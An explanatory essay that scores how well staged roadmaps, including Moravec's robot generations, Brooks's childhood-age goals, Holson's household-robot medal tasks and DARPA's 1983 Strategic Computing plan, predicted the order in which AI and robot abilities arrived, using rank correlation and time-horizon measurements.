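# How well staged roadmaps have predicted the order in which AI abilities arrived

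## What a staged roadmap claims and how its order can be checked

A staged roadmap, or ladder, is a list of abilities in the order its author expects machines to acquire them. Some include dates. Researchers, government agencies and companies have published roadmaps for AI and robots since the 1980s. The roboticist Hans Moravec described successive generations of robots, a US defence agency planned a series of military systems, and several AI companies now publish ranked levels of danger at which they promise stronger safeguards. An ability on such a list is a milestone if its author defines it precisely enough for someone else to judge whether a machine has reached it.

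A forecaster can get the order of abilities right and their dates wrong, or the reverse, though most arguments about roadmaps are about dates. Suppose someone expects ability A in 2000, B in 2010 and C in 2020, and they arrive in 2012, 2025 and 2040. The order is right, but every date is more than a decade too early. Suppose someone else expects A in 2024 and B in 2025, but B arrives in 2024 and A in 2025. Each date is off by only a year, but anyone who relied on the forecast would have prepared for the wrong ability first.

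That last case is why people pay attention to order in particular. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), argued that fully effective bans on commercially valuable technologies are nearly impossible, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers had its offensive forms, and vaccines and sensors ahead of biological weapons. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, distinguishes this concern from a general wish for delay. Someone who cares only about order would prefer a risky technology in 50 years over the same technology in 5 only if the delay made the protective development more likely to come first.

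The gaps between abilities can be short. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that when AI is progressing quickly, speeding up a risk-reducing ability by weeks or months could be enough for it to arrive before the risk-generating ability it counters. If so, the order of some pairs on any roadmap is close to chance, and a forecaster who gets one of them wrong may have misjudged the timing only slightly.

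### Forecasts, plans and classifications

Authors write staged lists for different purposes, and the purpose decides what would count as an error.

A forecast is a claim that A will come before B. The forecaster may have a theory of why, or may only have a hunch, as experts do when they give dates for dozens of milestones in a survey. Checking the forecast means looking up which came first.

A plan also gives a reason for its order, which is that the later stages need the earlier ones. The US semiconductor industry drew up a well-known one in the early 1990s, to keep research on many related technologies in step as chips became harder to shrink. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) lists its main targets in three-year steps from 1992 to 2007. The smallest feature on a chip was to shrink from 0.5 to 0.10 micrometres, and a memory chip was to grow from 16 megabits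 to 16 gigabits. The industry risked missing the dates, but it could hardly reach the targets out of order, because a factory that can print features of 0.18 micrometres has already got past 0.25.

Plans for AI usually make a bolder claim, that one ability is a building block of another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tests this on a small scale. The researchers followed language models through training and recorded when each task "emerged", meaning when a model's score passed a fixed level set above chance. Tasks emerged in much the same order across models, even where the training data differed. Copying text and simple cases of working out what a pronoun refers to came early, then changing upper case to lower, then changing the forms of words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Of 76 composite tasks, each built out of simpler ones, 54 emerged no earlier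 than their components, while the other 22 emerged before at least one component. Perhaps the models learned to do those 22 without the component, or perhaps the component's own test was harsher. Knowing that one task was built from another was therefore a decent guide to order but not a guarantee, even though the researchers had built the composite tasks themselves. The result concerns the training of single models, so it bears more on the logic of plans than on the history of the field.

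A classification sorts systems by what they can do and predicts nothing. The best-known example is the scale of six levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Automated driving*, a summary of the scale, states that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction," but people still read them as a timetable because they are numbered. Cars of a higher level could reach the market before cars of a lower level without making the classification wrong, though anyone who had used it as a forecast would be mistaken.

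### When an ability counts as having arrived

A milestone arrives when it is first met under a stated standard. Three standards are common: a demonstration (it worked at least once, perhaps under favourable conditions), reliable performance (it works nearly every time) and public use (ordinary people or firms depend on it). The choice of standard can reverse the order in which two milestones arrive. In the invented example below, X is a driving task and Y is reading a medical scan.

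| Standard of arrival | X | Y | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2008 | 2014 | X |
| Reliable performance | 2021 | 2017 | Y |
| Public use | 2022 | 2024 | X |

Suppose X is demonstrated before Y, but Y becomes dependable first because it is easier to make dependable. Y then takes seven years to win approval and be bought by hospitals, and X comes into use before it. The forecast "X before Y" is right if the test is first demonstration, wrong if it is dependability, and right if it is use.

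The reliability required can also change a ranking in real measurements. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents mostly on software tasks, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50% or 80%. In December 2025 it put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest figure it had published. At 80% the model's horizon was 27 minutes, shorter by a factor of nearly eleven and behind the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to the METR statement in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. Both models are now old, and this is a ranking of models,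 but a ranking of abilities can change in the same way.

A model that "succeeds half the time" on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The strictest standard of reliability, which is often the one a user cares about, is therefore the hardest to put a date on.

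The delay between reliable performance and public use can last decades. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, but people are only now noticing them. He also says that IBM's Watson excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in real-world settings.

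The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone planning for job losses should watch public use. For a dangerous ability, even waiting for a single demonstration may be too late, since an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

### Counting inversions

Once each milestone has an arrival date, scoring the order is simple. Take a roadmap that predicts A, B, C, D, and suppose the actual order is B, A, D, C. Four milestones make six pairs. Four of the pairs (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) came in the predicted order. The other two (A and B, C and D) came the wrong way round, and each of those is an inversion. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, is the number of pairs in the predicted order minus the number of inversions, divided by the number of pairs:

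τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

A perfect forecast scores 1, an exactly backwards one scores −1, and forecasts with no relation to the outcome average 0. If the score is τ, the share of pairs in the right order is 0.5 + τ/2. Here that share is 0.67, or four pairs in six. Brentnall and Cuzick (2016) set out this formula for medical statistics in *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data*. If two milestones arrive together, the pair adds nothing to the score and counts as half a correct pair in the share.

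A short list is weak evidence of forecasting skill because a random order can easily score well. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and 9 of these score 0.33 or better, so a random order would do this well more than a third of the time. The chance of a random order getting a perfect score is 1 in 24 with four items and 1 in 720 with six.

Tau also gives every pair the same weight. If the actual order is D, A, B, C, the forecaster put A, B and C in the right sequence and misplaced only D, but the score is 0. Whether that score is fair depends on what D is, and it seems too high if D was the dangerous ability that everyone expected last.

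Most AI roadmaps include open milestones, which no machine has reached yet. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Under their usual rule, as described in *Gene expression based survival prediction for cancer patients*, two patients can be compared if both deaths are on record, or if one patient was still under observation after the other had died. Similarly, a reached milestone can be compared with an open one, which can only come later, but two open milestones can't be compared with each other.

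Suppose that in the example only B and A have arrived so far, in that order, leaving C and D open. A and B are inverted, four pairs are in the predicted order, and the pair C and D is left out, so τ = (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. If D arrives next, the score falls to 0.33, and if C arrives next, it rises to 0.67. An open milestone can also lower the score before it is reached, because an ability that was predicted to come first and is still missing forms an inversion with every ability that has arrived.

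Interim scores tend to be too high. According to *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, the comparable pairs are not typical of all pairs, since two low-risk patients will probably both outlive the study, and their pair is then not counted. On a roadmap, the uncounted pairs are among the hardest milestones, where the forecaster had the least evidence. Brentnall and Cuzick show that the standard medical score is too high when a study stops before everyone has had the event, and that it changes with the length of the study. One remedy they suggest is to report the score for several stopping dates, which would also work for roadmaps.

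### How a good score can mislead

The arithmetic is reliable only if the milestones are clearly defined. "Understands speech" could mean taking dictation or following an argument at a noisy dinner, and the two may be decades apart. Numerical milestones are also uncertain, because the measurements behind them can be revised. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. A 20% cut would reduce a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes to 3 hours 51, so a milestone of "four-hour tasks" would no longer count as reached, even though the model had not changed.

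Vagueness does the most harm when the judge already knows what happened. Without being dishonest, the judge can pick the reading of "understands speech", or the standard for when it arrived, that makes an admired forecaster right. Writing down the definition and the standard for every milestone before looking up any dates guards against this.

How the abilities on the list were chosen also matters. Narayanan raises this issue against Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers leave out both groups because they find them uninteresting, and among the remaining tasks, those that are harder for people seem to be easier for machines.

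The choice of items can just as easily raise a roadmap's score. Adding "plays tic-tac-toe" to the front of the four-item example and "builds a Dyson sphere" (a structure enclosing a star) to the end increases the number of pairs to 15 but leaves only 2 inversions. τ rises from 0.33 to 0.73, even though the forecast for the original four items hasn't changed. Comparing τ between roadmaps therefore tells us little unless their lists are about equally hard to put in order.

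A roadmap can also steer the research it predicts. The semiconductor targets were meant to do so, and companies that coordinate their spending around a sequence have a good chance of producing it. In AI, a benchmark can have this effect even without a plan. Forethought observes that benchmarks tend to speed up progress on the abilities they measure, partly because a system can learn from automatic scores and partly because developers adopt the benchmarks as targets. When a funded plan comes true in order, the funding is partly responsible, so the result is weaker evidence that the planners knew which abilities were intrinsically harder.

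### Order within a domain and across domains

Some roadmaps list levels of a single ability, such as weaker and stronger hacking. Others list different abilities, such as hacking and weapons biology, and predict which will reach a given level first. The order of levels within one ability seems much safer to predict, because a system that can do the harder task should be able to do the easier one.

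Predicting the order of abilities is safer only if people can tell which ones are harder. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares human measures of how hard test questions are with a measure based on which questions language models get wrong. The two agreed weakly on ARC, a set of school science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam covering many subjects, they mostly showed no relation or a negative one. Yet models that weren't used to create the model-based measure also became steadily less accurate on questions it rated as harder. This suggests that questions within these subjects have a stable order of difficulty for models, which people are poor at guessing.

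Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take a human 2 to 4 hours and about half of those that take 4 to 16, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post about its time horizon. This reverses the expected order, even though the tasks appear to belong to one domain. Another commenter noted that the 2-to-4-hour tasks are mostly cybersecurity, which may explain the reversal. There are few tasks of this length, so chance may account for part of it, but a ranking of software tasks by length can evidently include an unintended comparison across domains.

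In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every 2 to 6 months. Their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter and growing at similar rates. METR calls the individual results noisy. Taken at face value, the gap is five to seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, screen-based work would reach any given horizon roughly two years after software.

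METR found that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling only about 0.6 times a year. A domain that improves this slowly can reach short horizons before a faster-improving domain but reach long ones after it. A forecast that one domain will come before another therefore needs to specify the level at which it compares them.

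## Ladders for robots since Moravec's four generations

The best-known ladder for robots comes from Moravec's book *Robot* (1998), which he condensed into a magazine article, *Rise of the Robots* (1999). The article describes four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that an owner could program for almost any simple chore. It pairs each generation with an animal whose brain, by Moravec's estimate, does about as much computing as the robot would, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

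| Generation | Computing power | New ability | Date in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage, all from fixed programs | 2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Adapting to a job through rewards and penalties | None |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Learning quickly by imitation and by rehearsing tasks in a mental simulation | None |
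| Human | 100 million MIPS | Abstract reasoning and generalisation | 2040 |

Even steps between the two dates would put the mouse generation around 2020 and the monkey generation around 2030.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina because scientists understood its circuits well. These circuits look for edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, making about ten detections a second in each, or ten million in all. From his own work on robot vision, Moravec knew that efficient software needs at least 100 instructions per detection. That makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina's 0.02 grams of tissue. A 1,500-gram human brain weighs 75,000 times as much, which gives 75 million MIPS, and he rounded this up to 100 million.

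Moravec assumed that a gram of any brain does as much computing as a gram of retina, so his method ranks animals by brain weight. The lizard generation's 5,000 MIPS corresponds to 0.1 grams of brain, and the monkey generation's 5 million MIPS to 100 grams. He took the link between an amount of computing and a particular ability from evolution, not from this arithmetic. He described his ladder as roughly retracing the evolution of human intelligence ten million times faster.

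Moravec's dates came from the falling price of computing. A typical personal computer in 1999 was about a million times too weak to match a human brain, and he expected the gap to close in 30 or 40 years. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so he was allowing 18 months to two years for each, although he put the pace in the 1990s at one doubling a year.

The hardware came sooner than that. Nvidia rates its A100 chip, introduced in 2020, at 312 trillion low-precision operations a second, about three times Moravec's figure for a human brain. These operations aren't quite the instructions he was counting, but even a tenth of that rate would put the chip well above the monkey generation. If computing power determined which abilities machines acquire, robots with a lizard's abilities should have been common by 2020.

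### The generations against real machines

Moravec had already postponed the lizard generation once. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected robots with reptile-like senses and movement to be possible within a decade. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2010, with small robot vacuum cleaners as an intermediate step.

The vacuum cleaners did become a mass product. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. But Moravec's lizard robot was meant to be as big as a person and able to switch between chores, and nobody was selling one in 2010 or 2020. In mid-2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He also had not seen a plausible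 demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van to just inside the front door.

Learning from rewards, the new ability of Moravec's mouse generation, arrived roughly on time. Laboratories were training robots this way by 2020. Brooks (2026) says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that recent humanoids learned their dances and somersaults by this method, and that they practise for the exact floor and walls used in the demonstration.

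Robots could therefore learn before any of them could do general housework. Moravec expected the reverse, because he thought programmers would write the programs for early chores by hand. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), published by Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, argues that nobody can write such programs well because people don't know consciously how they hold a knife or wipe a pan, so robots have to learn these skills from data.

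Parts of the monkey generation also came early. Imitation is now the usual way to teach a robot a household task. Moravec had expected thousands of programmers to build a simulation containing objects' names, values and proper places, but much of this knowledge has come from text and pictures instead. The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* (2026), that a model trained on such material already understands what a teapot is before it learns to move one. Learning is still slow because someone usually has to steer the robot through a task hundreds of times, whereas Moravec's monkey robot would have rehearsed it in simulation.

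### Why Moravec put reasoning last

Moravec's paradox goes back to his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he called reasoning comparatively easy for machines. It therefore seems odd that he reserved abstract reasoning for his last generation of robots.

Moravec's explanation was that the easy kind of reasoning was too shallow to be much use. Theorem provers and medical diagnosis programs already existed in 1999, and he expected the human generation of robots to combine far better versions of them with everything the monkey generation could do. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he said the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most human intelligence was unconscious and required "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". A robot would build this foundation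 in stages, as animals had, and only then could it reason well about the world.

Language models skipped the stages. Physical Intelligence pointed out in December 2025 that these models could solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil. Brooks, a persistent critic of claims for AI, grants in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that they became fluent with no experience of anything except language, which almost nobody in the field had expected. Moravec was arguably right that reasoning needs an enormous store of background knowledge, but he was wrong that a machine would have to get it by moving around.

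Robot builders now reverse the order of Moravec's ladder, starting with a model that already handles language and images and then teaching it to move. Training on language and images isn't enough by itself. When Physical Intelligence trained an ordinary vision-and-language model on a set of household tasks, without first training it on a wide range of robot data, the model completed none of them and got 9% of the way through on average.

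How well Moravec predicted the order depends on what counts as reaching the last stage. If any machine that reasons abstractly counts, then learning from rewards and abstract reasoning have arrived, in that order, but general chores and fast learning by rehearsal have not. Three of the five comparable pairs are inversions, and τ is −0.2. If only a robot that can also do everything lower on the ladder counts, abstract reasoning has not arrived either. Two of the three comparable pairs are then in the right order, and τ rises to 0.33. But this second definition makes reasoning last automatically, so Moravec deserves very little credit for the higher score.

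### Brooks's childhood ages

Brooks measured progress against children instead of animals. In 2005 The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* reported that his goals were the object recognition of a toddler and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV* (2018), had four:

- **Age two, object recognition.** The child knows a chair from its function even if it looks like no chair she has seen, and can judge whether a rock would do as a seat. After one drawing of a giraffe she can recognise giraffes in any form.
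- **Age four, language.** The child takes turns in conversation, follows many minutes of context, copes with noise and strong accents, and understands hypotheticals and nonsense talk.
- **Age six, dexterity.** The child ties shoelaces, uses chopsticks, folds clothes and can safely pick up a cat.
- **Age eight, social understanding.** The child can work out what other people want and believe, including when they are mistaken. If someone leaves the room and a toy is then in a different box, the child knows that this person will look in the old one.

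Brooks presented these as goals for researchers and didn't predict which would come first, so the list is ordered only by age. He wanted general competence that someone would recognise after spending a long time with both the machine and a child of that age, and he refused to define the goals by tests.

Object recognition came first if judged by test performance. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks dates neural networks' takeover of image labelling to 2012, and large language models to about a decade later. But labelling photographs falls well short of recognising that a rock can serve as a seat. By the standard Brooks set, language has the best claim to have come first. He wrote in his scorecard for 2024 that talking to ChatGPT no longer meant running into recognisable, repeated patterns. He still found memory missing, and in January 2026 he conceded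 that he had been too optimistic in expecting products with long-term context by 2025. The models handle far more complex sentences than any four-year-old, but a four-year-old also reads faces and the direction of people's gaze, so the match with his description is incomplete.

Social understanding is the hardest of the four to judge. Language models can solve written versions of the puzzle about the toy, but Brooks would call that performance, not competence. In 2018 he predicted that before 2050 no robot would understand human existence as a six-year-old does, and he hasn't withdrawn the prediction.

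Dexterity is clearly behind. Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes for 2040 at the latest. In 2025 he also predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036."

If we accept the test-based standard and assume that machines reached the two-year-old, four-year-old and eight-year-old goals in that order, with the six-year-old's manual dexterity still to come, then one of the six pairs is inverted and τ is 0.67. A random order of four items would score at least this well one time in six. By Brooks's own standard, only language may have arrived, in which case the score is almost no evidence about the predicted order.

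The ages also depend on which level of each skill Brooks chose. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* (2026), Holson judged that robots had "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer." If Brooks had asked for a three-year-old's dexterity, it might have arrived soon after language, and his list would have looked better ordered.

### Holson's household medals

Holson, who works with Brooks at the robot company Robust.AI, drew up a more precise ladder in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025). It has fifteen chores in five events, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each. Holson filmed himself doing all of them. A robot had to do the task on its own, in an uncut video at normal speed, taking no more than ten times as long as he had. One successful demonstration was enough.

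Holson ranked the tasks by the abilities that robots lacked. Robots had no sense of touch and no force feedback at the wrist, could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and were accurate only to perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. Folding a towel requires none of the missing abilities, which is why so many companies had videos of it. Holson chose tasks that he thought would require at least one of them.

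Physical Intelligence answered in December 2025 with a large batch of results. Tasks without a note in the table below are those the company demonstrated then.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics, October 2025) | Self-closing push door (open) | Self-closing pull door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt (open) |
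| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-poop bag | Peel an orange (Xingdong Era, April 2026) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

Scientific American credited Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks, a total that seems to include peeling an orange. The company's robot used a tool for this, which the rules forbade, and the company itself didn't count the attempt. Its robot also picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted it dropped into the robot's palm, and he later listed a one-handed version as unclaimed. A few months later, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange without tools and beat Physical Intelligence's times for the key and the sock, according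 to GMT8 Press in *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

Robots completed the tasks roughly in medal order, as far as anyone can tell. There are fifteen pairs of medals to compare, three in each event. Six pairs came in the order Holson predicted, and one, the silver and gold doors, came in the reverse order. The other eight count as ties, mostly because Physical Intelligence published both results on the same day. This gives a τ of 0.33. If the ties are left out, six of the seven remaining pairs match the prediction.

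The one inversion may not mean much. A robot that can pull a self-closing door open and get through before it shuts could presumably learn to push one open, and perhaps nobody wanted to film the easier task after the gold was won. The ties hide more of the differences in difficulty. Physical Intelligence thought the silver sandwich task was harder than the gold key task, because the robot has to scoop and spread with a delicate, changing force. The dress shirt task remained unsolved for a reason unrelated to skill: the company's gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

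Holson's timing was much further off. He expected a few bronzes in the first month or two, most of the silvers and golds over the following six months, and the hardest tasks after a year or more. Robots completed nearly all the tasks within three months.

Holson was also wrong about why the tasks were hard. He had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence used only cameras, including some on the wrist that show the rubber fingers and the bread deforming under pressure. This also counts against Brooks's argument, made three months earlier, that companies were collecting the wrong data by training robots on video without touch. Brooks can reply that he was writing about human-like hands with jointed fingers, whereas these robots used simple grippers. He can also point out that the robots were unreliable, succeeding 52% of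 the time on average after up to about nine hours of training data for most tasks. Holson thinks that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make them fail, and that each step towards general use seems to take ten times as much data. If a task counts as solved only when robots can do it reliably, all fifteen were probably still unsolved.

Even so, the results led Holson to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. In 2026 he published fifteen harder tasks, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and taking out the trash, a chore Moravec had assigned to the lizard generation. Some take much longer than those in the first set. Holson allows 46 minutes for the duvet cover, while Physical Intelligence announced in March 2026 that adding memory to its models had made tasks of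 more than ten minutes possible.

### Running records and unfinished housework

Walking robots improved even faster than household ones in 2026. In April, a humanoid from the company Honor ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human world record, according to The Rundown Robotics' *Humanoid smokes half-marathon record*. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes. In August, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Fung's *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* (2026).

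The robots did badly in the practical events at the same games. *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (Nature, 2026) notes that they struggled to hammer nails. The robotics professor Jonathan Roberts thinks the non-sporting events are the true test. These events involve more surprises than a running track does. Roberts explains that a cable may lie at the wrong angle or a package may shift, and the robot has to notice and recover without help.

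Homes contain people, and Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot because it may fall. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years off. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers, told journalists that the wait would be "a few" years. Scientific American quotes both men and reports that most humanoids are still learning from human operators or in simulators.

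The comparison with animals explains some of this. Running evolved far earlier than tool use, and robots could run long before they could hammer. But a lizard can also avoid obstacles as it runs across unfamiliar ground, while Scientific American describes a record-breaking type of robot sprinting into a wall. Robots gained speed without the perception that accompanies it in animals. Brooks included a short animal ladder in his 2018 predictions: an AI with the continuous existence of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. Neither has arrived, although machines can already write fluent essays.

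Computing power was the worst guide to the order in which abilities arrived. Moravec assigned 20,000 times as much to abstract reasoning as to simple chores, but reasoning came first. The age at which children learn an ability was a slightly better guide, mainly because both children and machines recognise objects and talk before they can use their hands skilfully. But it does not explain why machines could do olympiad-level mathematics before they could tie shoelaces. Physical Intelligence suggests that the amount of available data matters more than any of these. The web is full of written mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm across a greasy pan, because everyone knows how.

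Holson's medals did better than Moravec's generations or a random order, but he was ranking similar tasks over months, and he knew what robots could do at the time. Even this kind of prediction seems to be getting harder. One task in his second list was turning to page 67 of a paperback. He guessed that it might not be very difficult, but wrote that he felt "less confident in my guesses than I used to."

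## The US Strategic Computing plan of 1983

*Strategic Computing* (1983) is a ten-year plan for "machine intelligence" from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. It charts what computers should be able to do by various dates up to 1993. Unlike Moravec and Holson, DARPA could pay for the work needed to develop the abilities it listed.

The plan puts the cost of its first five years at about $600 million in the summary and $500 million in a later chapter. DARPA gave firm figures only for the first three years: $50 million, $95 million and $150 million. By 1993 DARPA had spent just over $1 billion, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the agency commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished.

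### The pyramid and the charts

DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid. Shared equipment, networks and chip-making services formed the base. The next levels were better chips and then new computer architectures, mostly parallel machines that do many calculations at once. These computers would run four "intelligent functions": vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The top level was three military applications: a driverless land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

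Higher levels of the pyramid were meant to set requirements for the lower levels, which would supply the abilities to meet them. The military vehicle, for example, needed vision, and vision needed fast computers. A university robot that found its own way along corridors took 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. DARPA estimated that the robot would need computers about a thousand times faster to move at walking pace, and that the vehicle would eventually need a trillion operations a second. Affordable computers of the time performed fewer than 100 million.

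The charts came out of a disagreement between Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, the agency's director. Kahn wanted to build up the lower layers and see what they made possible. Cooper had to sell the programme to Congress and insisted on applications and dates, so Kahn asked experts in each field where their work might be in five or ten years with enough money. For the vehicle, the programme manager Clint Kelly thought the vision researchers' answers were too cautious and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected and the two sides settled on something in between, so the dates were partly forecasts and partly the result of bargaining.

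| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise | Commands and database queries |
| 1988 | Matching landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, in low noise | Paragraph-length reports on one subject |
| 1989 | | 200 words of connected speech from any speaker, in severe noise | |
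| 1990 | Landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | | Conversation about a planning task |
| 1992 | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, any speaker, in moderate noise | |
| 1993 | | | Understanding streams of text and helping several users to plan |

The speech column alternates between small vocabularies in loud noise, for a cockpit, and large ones in quieter conditions, for a command centre. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* notes that DARPA set many such targets with the applications in mind. A chart for expert systems showed planned growth from about 2,000 rules to 30,000.

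DARPA described the charts as open to new opportunities and expected the plan to change as the technology developed.

### The vehicle's demonstrations

The vehicle had the most ambitious goal. It had to cross up to 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, planning its own route from a digital map, and then identify targets and report back. In August 1984, DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build it. The requirements and results in Roland and Shiman show that the yearly tests were much easier than the final goal.

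| Date | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow 1 km of fairly straight paved road, driving blind for at most a quarter of it | 1,016 metres at about 3.5 km/h, with 870 metres under visual control |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp curve, then stop at a junction, turn round and repeat the course, using vision throughout | Passed, but often behaved erratically |
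| Summer 1987 | None (an experiment by Hughes, another contractor) | Drove across country on a route it had planned, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h, average 10 km/h and avoid obstacles | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h, and steered round plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h |

On paper, the abilities arrived in the planned order, with road following first and obstacle avoidance and cross-country travel later. But the vehicle passed its tests partly because Martin Marietta had tailored it to one test track in Colorado. It had trouble with shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, and low autumn sun reflecting off pebbles in the road surface. The University of Maryland supplied one road-following program that worked only on flat ground, another that handled hills but not curves, and a third that handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers. Before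 one demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests in two months.

The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers visited the site. One of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the company was looking for existing techniques to get through each demonstration instead of using the programme's own research. DARPA dropped the yearly milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988. The Army hadn't asked for a robot vehicle and showed little interest in this one, which an officer said would be an easy target because it was so large, slow and white.

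### Why the layers did not feed one another

DARPA's plan depended on each layer being ready when the layer above needed it. The contract dates alone made this unlikely. Most of the vision researchers signed their contracts in 1985, and some not until 1986, but the vehicle had to drive in May 1985. Martin Marietta therefore bought parts already on the market. Carnegie Mellon's route-planning and obstacle-detection software reached the company in the summer of 1986. Warp, a parallel computer developed within the programme, arrived in the summer of 1987, a few months before DARPA gave up on the milestones. By then the lower layers were supplying technology to the ones above, but too late for most of the tests.

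The abilities also matured at very different rates, and DARPA had misjudged which were ready. It thought expert systems had made "perhaps the most stunning advances". The companies Teknowledge and IntelliCorp tried to build a general-purpose expert system that all the applications could use, but neither produced one good enough, so the application builders had to write their own. Speech recognition, which DARPA had abandoned in 1976 for lack of progress, reached its final target by the end of the programme.

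Vision did worst. DARPA had blamed slow computers for holding it back, but Roland and Shiman found that extra computing power helped vision less than any other field. The machines could process images but had no good method of interpreting them. Moravec made much the same mistake when he tied his robot generations to computing speed.

An application that needs several new abilities can't be finished until the slowest of them is ready. Suppose a system needs five components, each with a 70% chance of being ready on time. If those chances are independent, there is only a 17% chance that all five will be ready on time. DARPA's charts gave a date for each component but didn't account for the lower chance of having them all on time.

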